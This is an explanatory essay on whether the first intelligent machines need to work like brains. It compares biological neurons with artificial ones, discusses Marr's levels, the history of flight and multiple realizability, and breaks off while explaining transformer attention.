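# Must the first intelligent machines work like brains?

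## What would it mean for a machine to work like a brain?

Brains are the only systems known to have become intelligent without anyone building them, and people who want to build intelligent machines have long argued about how much of the brain they need to copy. The most literal approach is to reproduce a particular brain cell by cell. The opposite view is that the first intelligent machines may run on principles very different from those of nerve cells. "Works like a brain" can mean several things, so following the dispute requires some idea of what nerve cells do and what the so-called neurons in AI programs do.

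### Biological neurons

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals through thin branches called dendrites and sends signals to other cells through a fibre called an axon. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion connections between them, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*.

Two neurons meet at a synapse, where a gap of 20 to 50 nanometres usually separates them (Lovinger, 2008, *Communication Networks in the Brain*). The sending cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and binds to receptor proteins on the receiving cell. At fast synapses, the receptor is a channel that opens within milliseconds and lets charged atoms through the membrane. If sodium flows in, the voltage inside the cell moves towards the point at which the cell fires, and the synapse is called excitatory. If chloride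 flows in, the voltage moves away from that point or stays below it, and the synapse is called inhibitory.

In the textbook scheme, these small voltage changes then spread passively along the dendrites, fading and slowing as they go, and add up wherever they meet. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (Stingl, Draguhn and Both, 2024) describes this scheme before criticising it. A neuron typically has thousands or tens of thousands of synapses, so most single inputs contribute very little. Real dendrites do much more than add, but AI inherited the simple version.

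A patch of membrane near the start of the axon has a voltage threshold. If the combined voltage crosses it, the neuron produces a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon. A spike either happens or doesn't, but neurons can still signal quantities by firing more or less often. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science at the University of Manchester, gave Quanta Magazine the example of a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that registers how far the body has stretched. It fires more as the body stretches further.

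At the far end of the axon, the spike raises the concentration of calcium, which can make small packets of neurotransmitter fuse with the membrane and empty into the next synapse. Whether they do is a matter of chance, and *Molecular Machines Regulating the Release Probability of Synaptic Vesicles at the Active Zone* (Körber and Kuner, 2016) reports that the probability of release differs between synapses of the same type and even between synapses on the same axon.

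Synapses also change with experience. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that pathways in the brain strengthen with use. Experimenters later found a similar effect in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to record events. A burst of rapid stimulation left the synapses there lastingly stronger. *Genetic Mechanisms of Experience-Dependent Neuronal Plasticity* (West, 2025) attributes many forms of synaptic strengthening and weakening to the movement of one type of receptor into and out of the receiving cell's membrane.

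The rule that governs the change is less settled. Kampa and Maffei (2026), in *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*, point out that Hebb-style rules need events to coincide within milliseconds, whereas behaviour unfolds over seconds. They find a more recently described mechanism compelling, in which a prolonged voltage plateau in the dendrites strengthens whatever inputs were active within several seconds. This can make a hippocampal cell respond to a particular place after a single trial. They consider it an open question whether the mechanism operates beyond one part of the hippocampus. Anyone who claims that a machine learns "the way the brain does" therefore needs to specify which mechanism they mean.

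### Artificial neurons

An artificial neuron is a formula. It multiplies each of its inputs x by a number called a weight, w, adds up the products together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the total through a simple non-linear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose the three inputs are 1, 0.5 and 2, the weights are 0.8, −1 and 0.3, and the bias is −0.4. The products are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6, which sum to 0.9, and adding the bias gives 0.5. A common choice of f, the rectified linear function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so y = 0.5. If the second input rises to 1.5, its product becomes −1.5, the total falls to −0.5, and the output is 0.

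The weights represent synaptic strengths, with negative weights for inhibitory synapses, and the bias represents the threshold. The meaning of y is less obvious, since a spike is all or nothing and y can take many values. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an essay on how much AI gains from imitating biology, treats y as a firing rate, which also varies continuously. The essay notes that the rectified linear function stops resembling a neuron at high values, because its output grows without limit while a real neuron tires, or even dies, if it fires too much.

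A network consists of many such formulas, with the outputs of some used as inputs to others. Training it means adjusting the weights. The perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt publicised in 1958, changed its weights according to whether its predictions were right. Today's much deeper networks rely on backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error.

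The ancestor of all this is a paper by a neurophysiologist and a logician. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, made five assumptions about neurons:

- A neuron either fires or does not.
- It fires only if a fixed number of its synapses are active within a short window.
- The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse.
- A single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing altogether.
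- The wiring never changes.

Such units can do logic. Suppose a neuron needs two active synapses to fire. If cells A and B each supply one, it fires only when A *and* B are active. If each supplies two, it fires when A *or* B is active. If A supplies two and B has an inhibitory synapse, it fires when A *but not* B is active. McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets of these units can realise a large, precisely defined class of logical expressions.

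A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat, while one held there longer produces only cold. McCulloch and Pitts designed a net that reproduces this illusion. Its "heat" neuron fires if either the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was silent two steps earlier. Its "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two steps. They added that indefinitely many differently wired nets could follow the same rules, so no one could work out the wiring even from a complete record of the sensations.

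Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the 1943 framework is "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems. Its inventors had been fairly careful not to claim too much for it. They knew that neurons learn, and on paper they replaced a net that learns with an equivalent fictitious net whose connections stay fixed. But they wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Their proof is about what networks of simple units can compute, so it still holds even though real neurons turned out not to be simple.

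### Marr's levels of description

David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known version of the distinction between what a system does and how it does it. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels: what it computes and why, what representation and procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry them out.

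An abacus and a chip can both be used to add 37 and 5. At the level of computation the two additions are identical, since both turn that pair of numbers into 42. At the level of procedure they differ somewhat. The abacus user works in tens, gets 12 in the units column, leaves 2 there and carries 1. The chip works in twos, adding 100101 to 101 to get 101010, and carries twice. At the physical level they differ entirely, since the abacus uses beads on rods and the chip uses transistors.

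Marr used a supermarket cash register to explain the "why". A shop's rules are that buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for them in two piles comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. These rules define addition, so the machine should add, whatever it is made of. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the cash register. In other cases the procedure differs too. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), which presents an earlier version of the scheme with four levels, gives the example of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. A digital computer calculates it serially, while a laser and photographic plates can do it in parallel, with light.

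The levels do constrain one another. By Marr's figures, a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as cells. The computers of his day had about as many connections as switching elements, which suited them to doing things one after another. He thought a computer could still have the brain's abilities, since a programmer can rewrite any parallel procedure as a serial one. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how long a serial machine would take to get the same answer.

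Anyone can write down what a cash register should compute, but nobody has described nearly as precisely what an intelligent system should compute. Marr complained that researchers in both neuroscience and AI had neglected this question, which is the top level of his scheme. The scheme makes it reasonable to expect that different machinery could produce the same competence, but it provides no method for finding that machinery.

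### Six respects in which a machine can resemble a brain

Marr's levels help distinguish six ways a machine can resemble a brain: in its material, components, learning rule, overall architecture, internal representations and behaviour. Two machines show how independent these similarities are of one another.

One is the convolutional neural network, a type of program that recognises objects in pictures. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual system of cats passes signals through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details. Quanta Magazine reports that a simplified version of that layout is at the core of these networks. The other is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s by calculating many moves ahead under rules its programmers had supplied.

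| Respect | Marr's level | What a match would require | Convolutional network | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Physical | Living cells | No: silicon | No: silicon |
| Components | Physical | Units that work as neurons do | Loosely: weighted sums and a non-linear function | No: ordinary program steps |
| Learning rule | Procedure | Connections that change as synapses do | No demonstrated match: backpropagation | No: programmers supplied the rules |
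| Overall architecture | Procedure and physical | The brain's layers, regions and feedback loops | Partly: layers modelled on the visual system | No: a search through possible moves |
| Internal representations | Procedure | Similar information in a similar inner code | Partly: edges first, then larger shapes | No evident match |
| Behaviour | Computation | The same outputs for the same inputs | In naming objects | In playing strong chess |

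Deep Blue matches a brain only in behaviour, the bottom row, and only when playing chess. A machine can also share a brain's material without necessarily sharing its architecture or behaviour. For example, Mattia Gazzola's team at the University of Illinois is attaching living neurons to artificial components, according to Quanta Magazine.

Two systems that end up behaving alike can also have learned in very different ways. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play the board game Go better than any human. It played 4.9 million games in 36 hours of training, which the essay equates to about 559 years of non-stop play at human speed.

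### Three routes to an intelligent machine

Brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity from measurements of its parts and connections. Its appeal is that it might work without a theory of intelligence, because a model that copies those parts and connections accurately enough should also reproduce the brain's abilities.

Brain-inspired AI borrows principles from neuroscience without copying any particular brain. Examples include convolutional networks and some current experiments. For instance, Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University programmed artificial neurons to fire at different rates, as biological ones do. The networks learned better in this preliminary work, according to Quanta Magazine.

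The remaining route is engineering that takes nothing from the brain. Deep Blue is a fairly pure example. Most modern systems combine ideas from biology and mathematics. The layout of convolutional networks is based on the visual system, but *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* traces the backpropagation that trains them to methods for calculating derivatives that did not come from the study of brains.

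These routes are based on where a machine's design came from, while the table is based on how the machine turned out. The two classifications can differ, because engineers who never thought about neurons might still build a system whose inner workings resemble a brain's.

### What "intelligent" and "first" mean

In this debate, an intelligent machine is one that is competent at many kinds of task. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* instead defines intelligence as a predominantly human ability to do things that are generally hard for computers and animals. Under that definition, a task stops counting once computers master it, so breadth is a steadier test. Deep Blue could choose a world-class chess move, but a person had to move the piece because nobody had managed to reduce the abilities needed to recognise and handle objects to rules. How much breadth is enough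 is a matter of judgement, so people may disagree about which machine was the first to qualify.

Whether such a machine would be conscious is a separate question. Someone could believe that only living neurons can feel anything and still expect a silicon machine to outperform people at every task. Cobb told Quanta Magazine that AI systems "do not understand anything." This is a testable claim about their intelligence if it means that they will fail at certain tasks, but not if it would still stand after they succeeded at everything.

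The word "first" makes the claim harder to establish than it looks. Marr's argument supports the possibility of an intelligent machine unlike a brain, but it does not show that such a machine would come before a copied brain, since the unfamiliar design might be so hard to find that emulation succeeds sooner. Equally, a successful emulation decades after the first intelligent machine would not be evidence against the claim. If the first machine has to be a copy, its arrival depends on how quickly neuroscientists can measure brains and modellers can reproduce them. If it doesn't, engineers could build it while much of the brain remains unexplained. Since the claim is only that the first machines *may* work differently, an opponent has to show either that intelligence depends on the brain's own way of working or that every other route is slower.

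## What does comparing a spacecraft with a fruit fly prove?

A fruit fly and a spacecraft can both leave the ground, although they have almost no parts in common. One argument about machine intelligence is based on this comparison. Nobody had to copy a fly to reach orbit, so perhaps nobody has to copy a brain to build an intelligent machine, and the first one may work as differently from a brain as a spacecraft does from a fly.

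### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Fruit flies and spacecraft both travel above the ground, by very different mechanisms.
2. So evolution's way of producing an ability isn't always the only way.
3. Intelligence is an ability that mechanisms very different from neurons could also produce.
4. Engineers can find and build one of those mechanisms before anyone manages to copy a brain.

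Conclusion: the first intelligent machines may work very differently from brains, and nobody needs to copy a brain to build one.

The first two premises are true, and they answer the argument that intelligence must require neurons because every intelligent creature so far has had them. By the same reasoning, every flying machine would have to flap its wings. But the first two premises don't establish the third, because intelligence could have only one possible mechanism even if flight has many. The fourth is about engineering and timing and needs its own evidence.

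The two halves of the conclusion also differ in strength. The first machines *may* work differently from brains as long as a different mechanism has a reasonable chance of coming first. But the claim that nobody *needs* to copy a brain is true only if such a mechanism exists and engineers can develop it.

### Turing's remark and the comparison with birds

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, considered a similar possibility in 1950. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing raised what he considered a strong objection, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but fail the test only because it is very different from what a person does. He replied that nobody need worry about this if a machine passed anyway.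 He was defending the test, so he left open how likely it was that a machine would think so differently from a person.

Turing was more definite about materials, arguing that electricity could not be essential. Some people thought it important that nervous systems and modern computers both use electricity. But Charles Babbage had designed an entirely mechanical general-purpose computer in the nineteenth century, and it could in principle have carried out the same calculations. Turing advised looking for similarities in mathematical function instead.

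Turing did model the abstract machine in his 1936 paper on a person calculating with pencil and paper, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *Avoid the cerebral blind alley*. In Marr's terms, Turing borrowed the procedure and ignored the physical parts. Brooks worries that researchers have modelled brains and computers on each other ever since, and so have missed kinds of model that resemble neither.

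The comparison between aeroplanes and birds is better known than the one with spacecraft. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) quotes the version in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook, which says that artificial flight succeeded because the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, an essay opposing the plan to copy brains in software, observes that engineers did not learn to fly by scanning and copying birds. It allows that nature may have inspired them and proved that flight was possible.

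Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a recent version in *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They warn against generalising from a single example. Someone who had seen human arms but no robotic ones might expect a robotic arm to bleed when cut. Someone who knew only neurons, which need about a millisecond to recover after each spike, might expect any small computing element to need a similar recovery time. Yet a transistor can operate at 800 gigahertz, about 800 million times faster. They explain that a neuron has to be a living cell as well as a switch, so it builds its firing mechanism from the cell's own machinery and runs on nutrients from the blood, while a transistor can be a few atoms wide.

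Only experimental transistors reach 800 gigahertz. An ordinary computer's processor runs at a few gigahertz, which is still millions of times faster than a neuron, so the example remains valid.

Yudkowsky and Soares's next step is weaker. They expect that anyone who knew the details of an AI would find that it works "in a completely different way" from a brain. Engineers can tell which facts about neurons and birds to ignore because they know how transistors and aeroplanes work. But Yudkowsky and Soares also point out in the supplement that nobody knows how modern AI systems work inside. Without that knowledge, saying that an AI works completely differently from a brain is as much a guess as saying that it closely resembles one, and researchers have to compare trained networks with brain recordings to find out. In a footnote to the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares make the more modest claim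 that engineers can still learn something about aerodynamics from birds, even though aircraft operate under very different constraints.

### How a fly and a rocket stay up

A fruit fly weighs about a milligram and beats its wings some 200 times a second. Each wing sweeps back and forth at a steep angle to the air and flips over at the end of every stroke, so that the same edge always leads. The air can't bend smoothly around that edge, so it rolls up into a vortex, a small whirl on top of the wing. The pressure inside the vortex is low, so the higher pressure underneath pushes the wing up. An aeroplane wing held at such a steep angle would soon lose its vortex and stall, but the fly's wing travels only a few times its own width before it reverses.

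In 1999 the biologist Michael Dickinson and two colleagues measured these forces with a robotic wing about 100 times as long as a fly's, which flapped once every several seconds in a tank of mineral oil. They found that the flip at the end of the stroke generates extra lift. A big, slow wing in oil can stand in for a tiny, fast one in air because the pattern of flow depends on a single ratio, the Reynolds number:

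Re = speed × width ÷ kinematic viscosity

A fly's wing is about 0.8 millimetres wide and moves at about 2.5 metres per second. The kinematic viscosity of air, which measures how strongly it resists flowing relative to its density, is about 0.000015 square metres per second. Multiplying the wing's width by its speed and dividing by this viscosity gives a ratio of about 130. Any wing with the same shape, motion and ratio produces the same flow, whatever its size or the fluid around it. Physicists can therefore say exactly which facts about a fly's wing matter to the airflow.

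To stay up, the fly has to push air down. The upward force on it equals the mass of air it moves each second times the speed it gives that air. If the air leaves at about one metre per second, a one-milligram fly has to move roughly ten milligrams of air every second, or ten times its own mass.

A rocket also pushes matter away, but it carries that matter with it and so doesn't need any air. Suppose a rocket of mass m throws out a small amount of gas, of mass δ, at speed v_e. The gas gains momentum δ × v_e in one direction and the rocket gains the same amount in the other, so the rocket's speed rises by v_e × δ/m. As the propellant burns, m shrinks, and each further kilogram of gas adds more speed than the one before. Adding up these small gains, from the starting mass m₀ to the final mass m₁, gives the rocket equation:

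Δv = v_e ln(m₀/m₁)

Reaching a low orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second. Most of this is orbital speed, and the rest makes up for losses to gravity and air resistance during the climb. With an exhaust speed of 3.5 kilometres per second, m₀/m₁ is e^(9.4/3.5), or about 15. Propellant must therefore make up about 93% of the rocket's mass at launch. The engines, tanks and cargo have to fit within the other 7%, which is why engineers build rockets in stages and drop each one when it is empty.

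A fly and a rocket both obey the law of conservation of momentum. The fly pushes a large mass of air slowly, while the rocket pushes a small mass of gas fast. The same law explains why they need different amounts of power. The power needed is half the force multiplied by the speed of the air or gas, so a rocket uses about 3,500 times as much power as a fly for each unit of force, but it can work in a vacuum.

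Fruit flies and some spacecraft even sense rotation in the same way. Dickinson's talk *How a fly flies* describes the fly's halteres, small organs that beat at about 200 hertz and work as gyroscopes. The fly uses them to sense that its body is turning and to correct its course very quickly. Some spacecraft, including the Cassini probe to Saturn, have carried gyroscopes with a vibrating part that detects rotation by the same physical effect. So evolution and engineers can arrive at similar solutions to the same problem, even in a pair that people chose for being so different.

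### Does intelligence have a law of its own?

Aircraft designers can ignore most facts about birds because they have equations for airflow. In *The Story of Airplane Wings*, Greydanus (2020) sets out to explain those equations and then derive a wing from scratch. A comparable theory of intelligence would describe what any intelligent system has to do and what resources each way of doing it requires.

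Probability theory may be part of what brains and intelligent machines have in common. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of those cases but also gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy patients. Out of 10,000 patients, 100 are ill, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy patients, 891 also test positive. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 90 in 981 chance of being ill, or about 9%. Any system that makes good predictions about these patients has to arrive at about 9%, whether it is made of neurons or transistors.

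The rule determines the right answer but not how to compute it. Most real problems involve far too many possibilities to count this way, so a working system has to take shortcuts. Probability theory alone doesn't determine which ones, and brains and computers might take different ones. Intelligence also has no counterpart to the rocket equation, which lets an engineer calculate how much propellant a mission needs before building anything. AI developers measure how a program's errors fall as they make it larger and train it on more data, but those measurements come from particular families of program and don't apply to every possible intelligent system.

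If intelligence had a law, brains and machines would both have to satisfy it, so they would be alike in at least that respect. In Marr's terms, they would match at the level of what they compute but could still differ completely in procedure and physical parts. The spacecraft comparison is compatible with this because it supports only a difference in mechanism. Someone who studies the brain to learn what an intelligent system should compute can fully accept the comparison.

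### The fly and the spacecraft do different jobs

A spacecraft and a fruit fly do different jobs. A spacecraft in orbit usually has its main engines off and is falling around the Earth, moving sideways fast enough not to hit the ground. A fly can hover, dodge a hand and land upside down on a ceiling, but it could never reach orbit. Different jobs naturally call for different mechanisms. To support the argument, we would need an example of different mechanisms doing the same job.

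Deep Blue is better evidence in this respect, because it and Garry Kasparov competed in the same games using different methods. But chess is a single, narrow task, which limits the example.

Intelligence covers many jobs, and people disagree about which ones count. *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2017), a commentary from the company Vicarious AI, illustrates the danger with a cartoon. A flight researcher who takes no inspiration from birds writes down a mathematical goal for flight and ends up with a catapult, which does get things into the air. The commentary concludes that anyone trying to build general intelligence should pay attention to how deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, differs from human intelligence.

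The cartoon is a good warning about vague goals, but the researcher could also have avoided the catapult by writing down a better one, such as staying up for an hour and landing where the pilot wants. An aeroplane meets that goal without flapping. Looking at birds helps the researcher notice missing requirements, but that is different from learning how to build the machine.

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) also reject the comparison with aeroplanes, partly because aeronautical engineers don't aim at "bird-level" flight, whereas many AI researchers aim at human-level intelligence. An airliner can carry hundreds of people across an ocean, and its engineers don't need it to perch on a branch. But a machine that proved theorems and couldn't find its way around a kitchen would fall short of what many people mean by human-level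 intelligence.

Engineers who want an animal's abilities have sometimes copied its mechanism. According to *Biological Engineering* (2025), fixed-wing aircraft still can't hover or manoeuvre as well as animals, and small machines that imitate animals' flapping wings now offer better precision and energy efficiency. But helicopters and four-rotor drones can also hover, and they use spinning blades, which no flying animal has.

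Zador and colleagues propose using animals' abilities as the standard for machines. In their "embodied Turing test", an artificial beaver would have to build dams and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees, and each would pass if nobody could tell its behaviour from the real animal's. This would be a far broader test than chess, but it would still test only behaviour, so a robot beaver could pass with any kind of mechanism controlling it. Zador and colleagues expect that studying animals' neural circuits will greatly speed up the search for designs that pass. That claim is about the fastest route, so it bears on the fourth premise, about timing, and doesn't count against the third, about what mechanisms could work.

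### What the history of flight says about "first"

The spacecraft is an odd choice for an argument about *first* machines, because people had already been flying for 174 years when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957.

The first machine to carry people in free flight was a hot-air balloon built by the Montgolfier brothers, which took two men across Paris on 21 November 1783. A balloon floats because it weighs less than the air it displaces, without wings or anything else copied from birds. Air at 100 °C is lighter than air at 15 °C by about 0.28 kilograms per cubic metre, so a balloon of 1,500 cubic metres can lift about 420 kilograms, including its own fabric.

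A balloon can also stay up without continually pushing air down. Someone in 1780 who had correctly worked out that birds fly by pushing air down might have concluded that every flying machine must do the same. Balloons would have proved them wrong within three years. Balloons obey the law of momentum too, so the mistake would have been to treat one way of satisfying the law as the only way. A theory of intelligence based only on brains could be wrong for the same reason.

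The aeroplane's design did come partly from birds. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s, based his work on a study of birds, especially storks. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The pilot could twist the wings in a similar way on the Wright brothers' gliders and on the powered aircraft they flew in 1903.

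But the Wright brothers also needed methods that had nothing to do with birds. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published figures, so they built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 small model wings. They then added a petrol engine and propellers. Russell and Norvig are right that the wind tunnel mattered, but they wrongly suggest that the brothers succeeded by ignoring birds. Zador and colleagues also object that the pioneers of aviation studied birds.

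Orville Wright later compared learning the secret of flight from a bird to learning a trick from a magician. Once you know the trick, you notice things you had missed. If intelligence is similar, engineers may not recognise which features of the brain matter until they have built something that works. Neuroscience would then be more useful for explaining why the machine works than for building it.

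Machines that flap their wings have a longer but less successful history. In the early 1870s, three decades before the Wrights' powered aircraft, French inventors flew small flapping models driven by twisted rubber, but these were toys that carried nobody. A human-powered aircraft from the University of Toronto flapped its wings and flew for about 20 seconds in 2010, and a Harvard team reported controlled flight by an insect-sized flapping robot in 2013. Close copying was the slowest route to flight. The robot, which copied a flying animal much more closely than the rubber-driven models did, came 230 years after the first balloon and more than half a century after the first satellite.

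### Is AI more like an aeroplane or a balloon?

One argument for comparing artificial neural networks with aeroplanes is that engineers developed both by simplifying one feature from biology, leaving out most of the rest, and improving the result by trial and measurement. An aeroplane has curved wings like a bird's, but it has no feathers and doesn't flap. An artificial neural network has units that add up weighted inputs, and connections that change with experience, but it has no spikes, neurotransmitters or living cells.

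On this view, the AI counterpart of the balloon is a program like Deep Blue, whose rules came from its programmers. The order of events fits too. Airships, which are balloons with engines, first flew in 1852, half a century before the Wright brothers' airplane. Deep Blue won its match in 1997, before neural networks came to dominate AI in the 2010s. Someone who said in 2000 that AI was nothing like a brain was right about the most famous AI of the time, just as someone who said in 1880 that flying machines were nothing like birds was right about airships.

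The comparison assumes that the network produces the system's abilities, as a wing holds up an aeroplane. This isn't obvious, because backpropagation came from methods for calculating derivatives, the chips came from electronics, and people wrote most of the text that language models learn from. If these explain most of what modern AI can do, the resemblance to neurons might be more like feathers, which aeroplanes don't need, than wings. Deciding between these readings requires knowing where particular techniques came from and how performance changes when engineers remove them.

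If AI is like the aeroplane, the spacecraft comparison exaggerates how different the first intelligent machines will be from brains. An aeroplane and a pigeon work differently in most details, but the same theory of lift covers both, and the first intelligent machines might differ from brains about as much. The practical half of the argument would still hold, since engineers would not have to copy the brain, just as the Wrights did not have to copy a pigeon.

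### Can different materials support the same abilities?

The third premise is that mechanisms very different from neurons could produce intelligence. This is a version of what philosophers call multiple realizability, the thesis that different kinds of physical systems can produce the same mental capacity.

Hilary Putnam made the thesis famous in *Psychological Predicates* (1967). He argued against the view that pain simply is a particular state of the brain. If that were true, every creature in pain, whether a person, a reptile, an octopus or an alien, would have to be in the same physical and chemical state. Putnam thought this very unlikely. He proposed that a state is pain because of its function, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states and what behaviour it leads to. Anything with the right organisation could then be in pain, whatever it was made of.

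He later gave a simple example of why material details can be irrelevant. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the board and peg are rigid and have certain shapes. Listing the positions of all their atoms would add nothing useful, and the same explanation would work for wood or steel.

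Jerry Fodor extended the idea to scientific laws in *Special Sciences* (1974). One of his examples was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Money can be coins, banknotes or figures on a cheque, and no physical description fits all these things and nothing else. If the law holds, it holds because of the role money plays in exchange. Fodor argued that laws of psychology could similarly hold for creatures that are physically very different.

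These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. An octopus's brain is laid out very differently from a person's, but it still consists of neurons that send spikes and connect through synapses. Putnam's octopus therefore supports the claim that different brain architectures can produce an ability, but it can't show that anything other than neurons can. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale accused philosophers of describing minds coarsely and brains finely. For example, a coarse description of hunger applies to both people and octopuses, but it is compared with a detailed description of their brains. If both were described at the same level of detail, much of the contrast might disappear.

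Ned Block raised another difficulty in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1997). In Walt Disney's films a teacup can talk, but in the real world anything that talks needs far more internal structure than a teacup has. The laws of nature limit which designs can do a given job, and a more demanding job may allow fewer of them. Perhaps only a few designs can do everything an intelligent creature does, and they might have a lot in common.

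Rosa Cao goes further in *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism* (2022), arguing that function constrains material much more than Putnam assumed, because the functions of biological parts are so rich. Some neurons, for example, release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes and affects cells with which the neuron has no synapse. A silicon device that took over every function of such a neuron would have to make the gas, release it at the right moments and respond to it as a neuron does. If it also performed the neuron's other chemical, electrical and metabolic functions, it would start to look a lot like a neuron.

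Cao argues persuasively that silicon could not easily take over all the functions of a living neuron. This may matter to brain emulation too, depending on how much of a neuron's detail a copy would have to reproduce. It weakens much less the claim that a machine could be competent without being brain-like. Someone playing chess by post sees only the moves, so nitric oxide in the opponent's brain matters only if it changes them. To be competent, a machine has to match the brain's coarse functions, such as remembering what happened, predicting what comes next and choosing what to do, but it can carry them out in its own way, as the abacus and the chip do when they add.

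The reply doesn't fully answer Block. Coarse functions can still be demanding, and conceivably only something with brain-like parts could carry them all out fast enough to be useful. But anyone who makes this objection should name the ability that other mechanisms can't supply. Chess once seemed a plausible candidate, but computers now play it well without working like brains.

Some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Even if they are right, a machine that felt nothing could still prove theorems or run a company.

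### Possible, feasible and likely

Block also described a machine that is possible in principle but that no one could build. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could say in a conversation of a fixed length. It would converse as well as a person just by looking up each reply, which is very unlike how a brain works.

Nobody could build a machine that stored an entry for every sensible passage of text. Printed English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, sensible passages of 1,000 characters, which is less than two minutes of talk. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine has limited storage, so it must reuse what it knows in new combinations, as brains must. These physical limits rule out many of the strangest possibilities and may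 push the remaining designs towards some of the same solutions.

An inefficient design can still come first if engineers can afford to build and run it. Zador and colleagues put the energy for training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, at over 1,000 megawatt-hours, and the power of a human brain at about 20 watts. That much energy would run one brain for about 5,700 years. OpenAI still trained the model, and could then make as many copies as it liked without training it again. Rockets are also less efficient than flies, but people launch them because they do something worth paying for.

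Neither philosophy nor physics can settle which mechanism is likely to come first. The history of flight supports the fourth premise, since balloons, aeroplanes and spacecraft all came before a convincing copy of a flying insect. Other technologies follow the same pattern. For example, people used wheeled carts thousands of years before anyone built a walking robot.

Medicine provides an exception. The first effective treatment for diabetes, in 1922, used insulin from animals, not an unrelated molecule that engineers had invented to do the same job. Insulin has to fit receptors in the patient's body, so its exact structure matters. The same would be true of an intelligent machine that had to fit into a living brain. But a proof or a factory plan doesn't have to fit a receptor, so there is less reason to think the first machine to produce one must share the brain's parts.

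## How far do today's AI systems differ from biological neurons?

Most of today's candidates for the first intelligent machines are large language models, which produce text, computer code and commands by predicting one small piece at a time. Most use the transformer, a network design that Vaswani and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. AI companies publish little about how their newest models are built, so a comparison with neurons has to rely on the general design and on older models such as GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published in 2020.

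### One word's path through a transformer

When a person types "river bank" for a language model to continue, a program first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. Here each word is one token. A brain has to divide speech into words itself, because speakers rarely pause between them. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) played babies two minutes of an invented language without pauses. The babies could then tell its words from syllable sequences that ran across a word boundary.

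A language model uses a table to replace each token with a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-3 uses 12,288 numbers per token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Training sets the numbers, and tokens that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. The brain's counterpart seems to be a pattern of activity across many neurons, though nobody has worked out the full code. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali et al., 2024) reports that, as people listened to sentences, some neurons at the front of the brain responded mainly to words with related meanings.

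At this point "bank" has the same vector whether it means the edge of a river or a place that lends money. Attention resolves this by mixing in information from other tokens. The model multiplies each token's vector by three sets of learned weights to produce three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another's key gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first, and the value is the information that the second contributes. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole calculation as:

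Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token. QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products to get a score. d is how many numbers a key contains. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

Suppose that keys have four numbers, so √d is 2, and that the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

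| Token | Key | Score against the query for "bank" | Score ÷ 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
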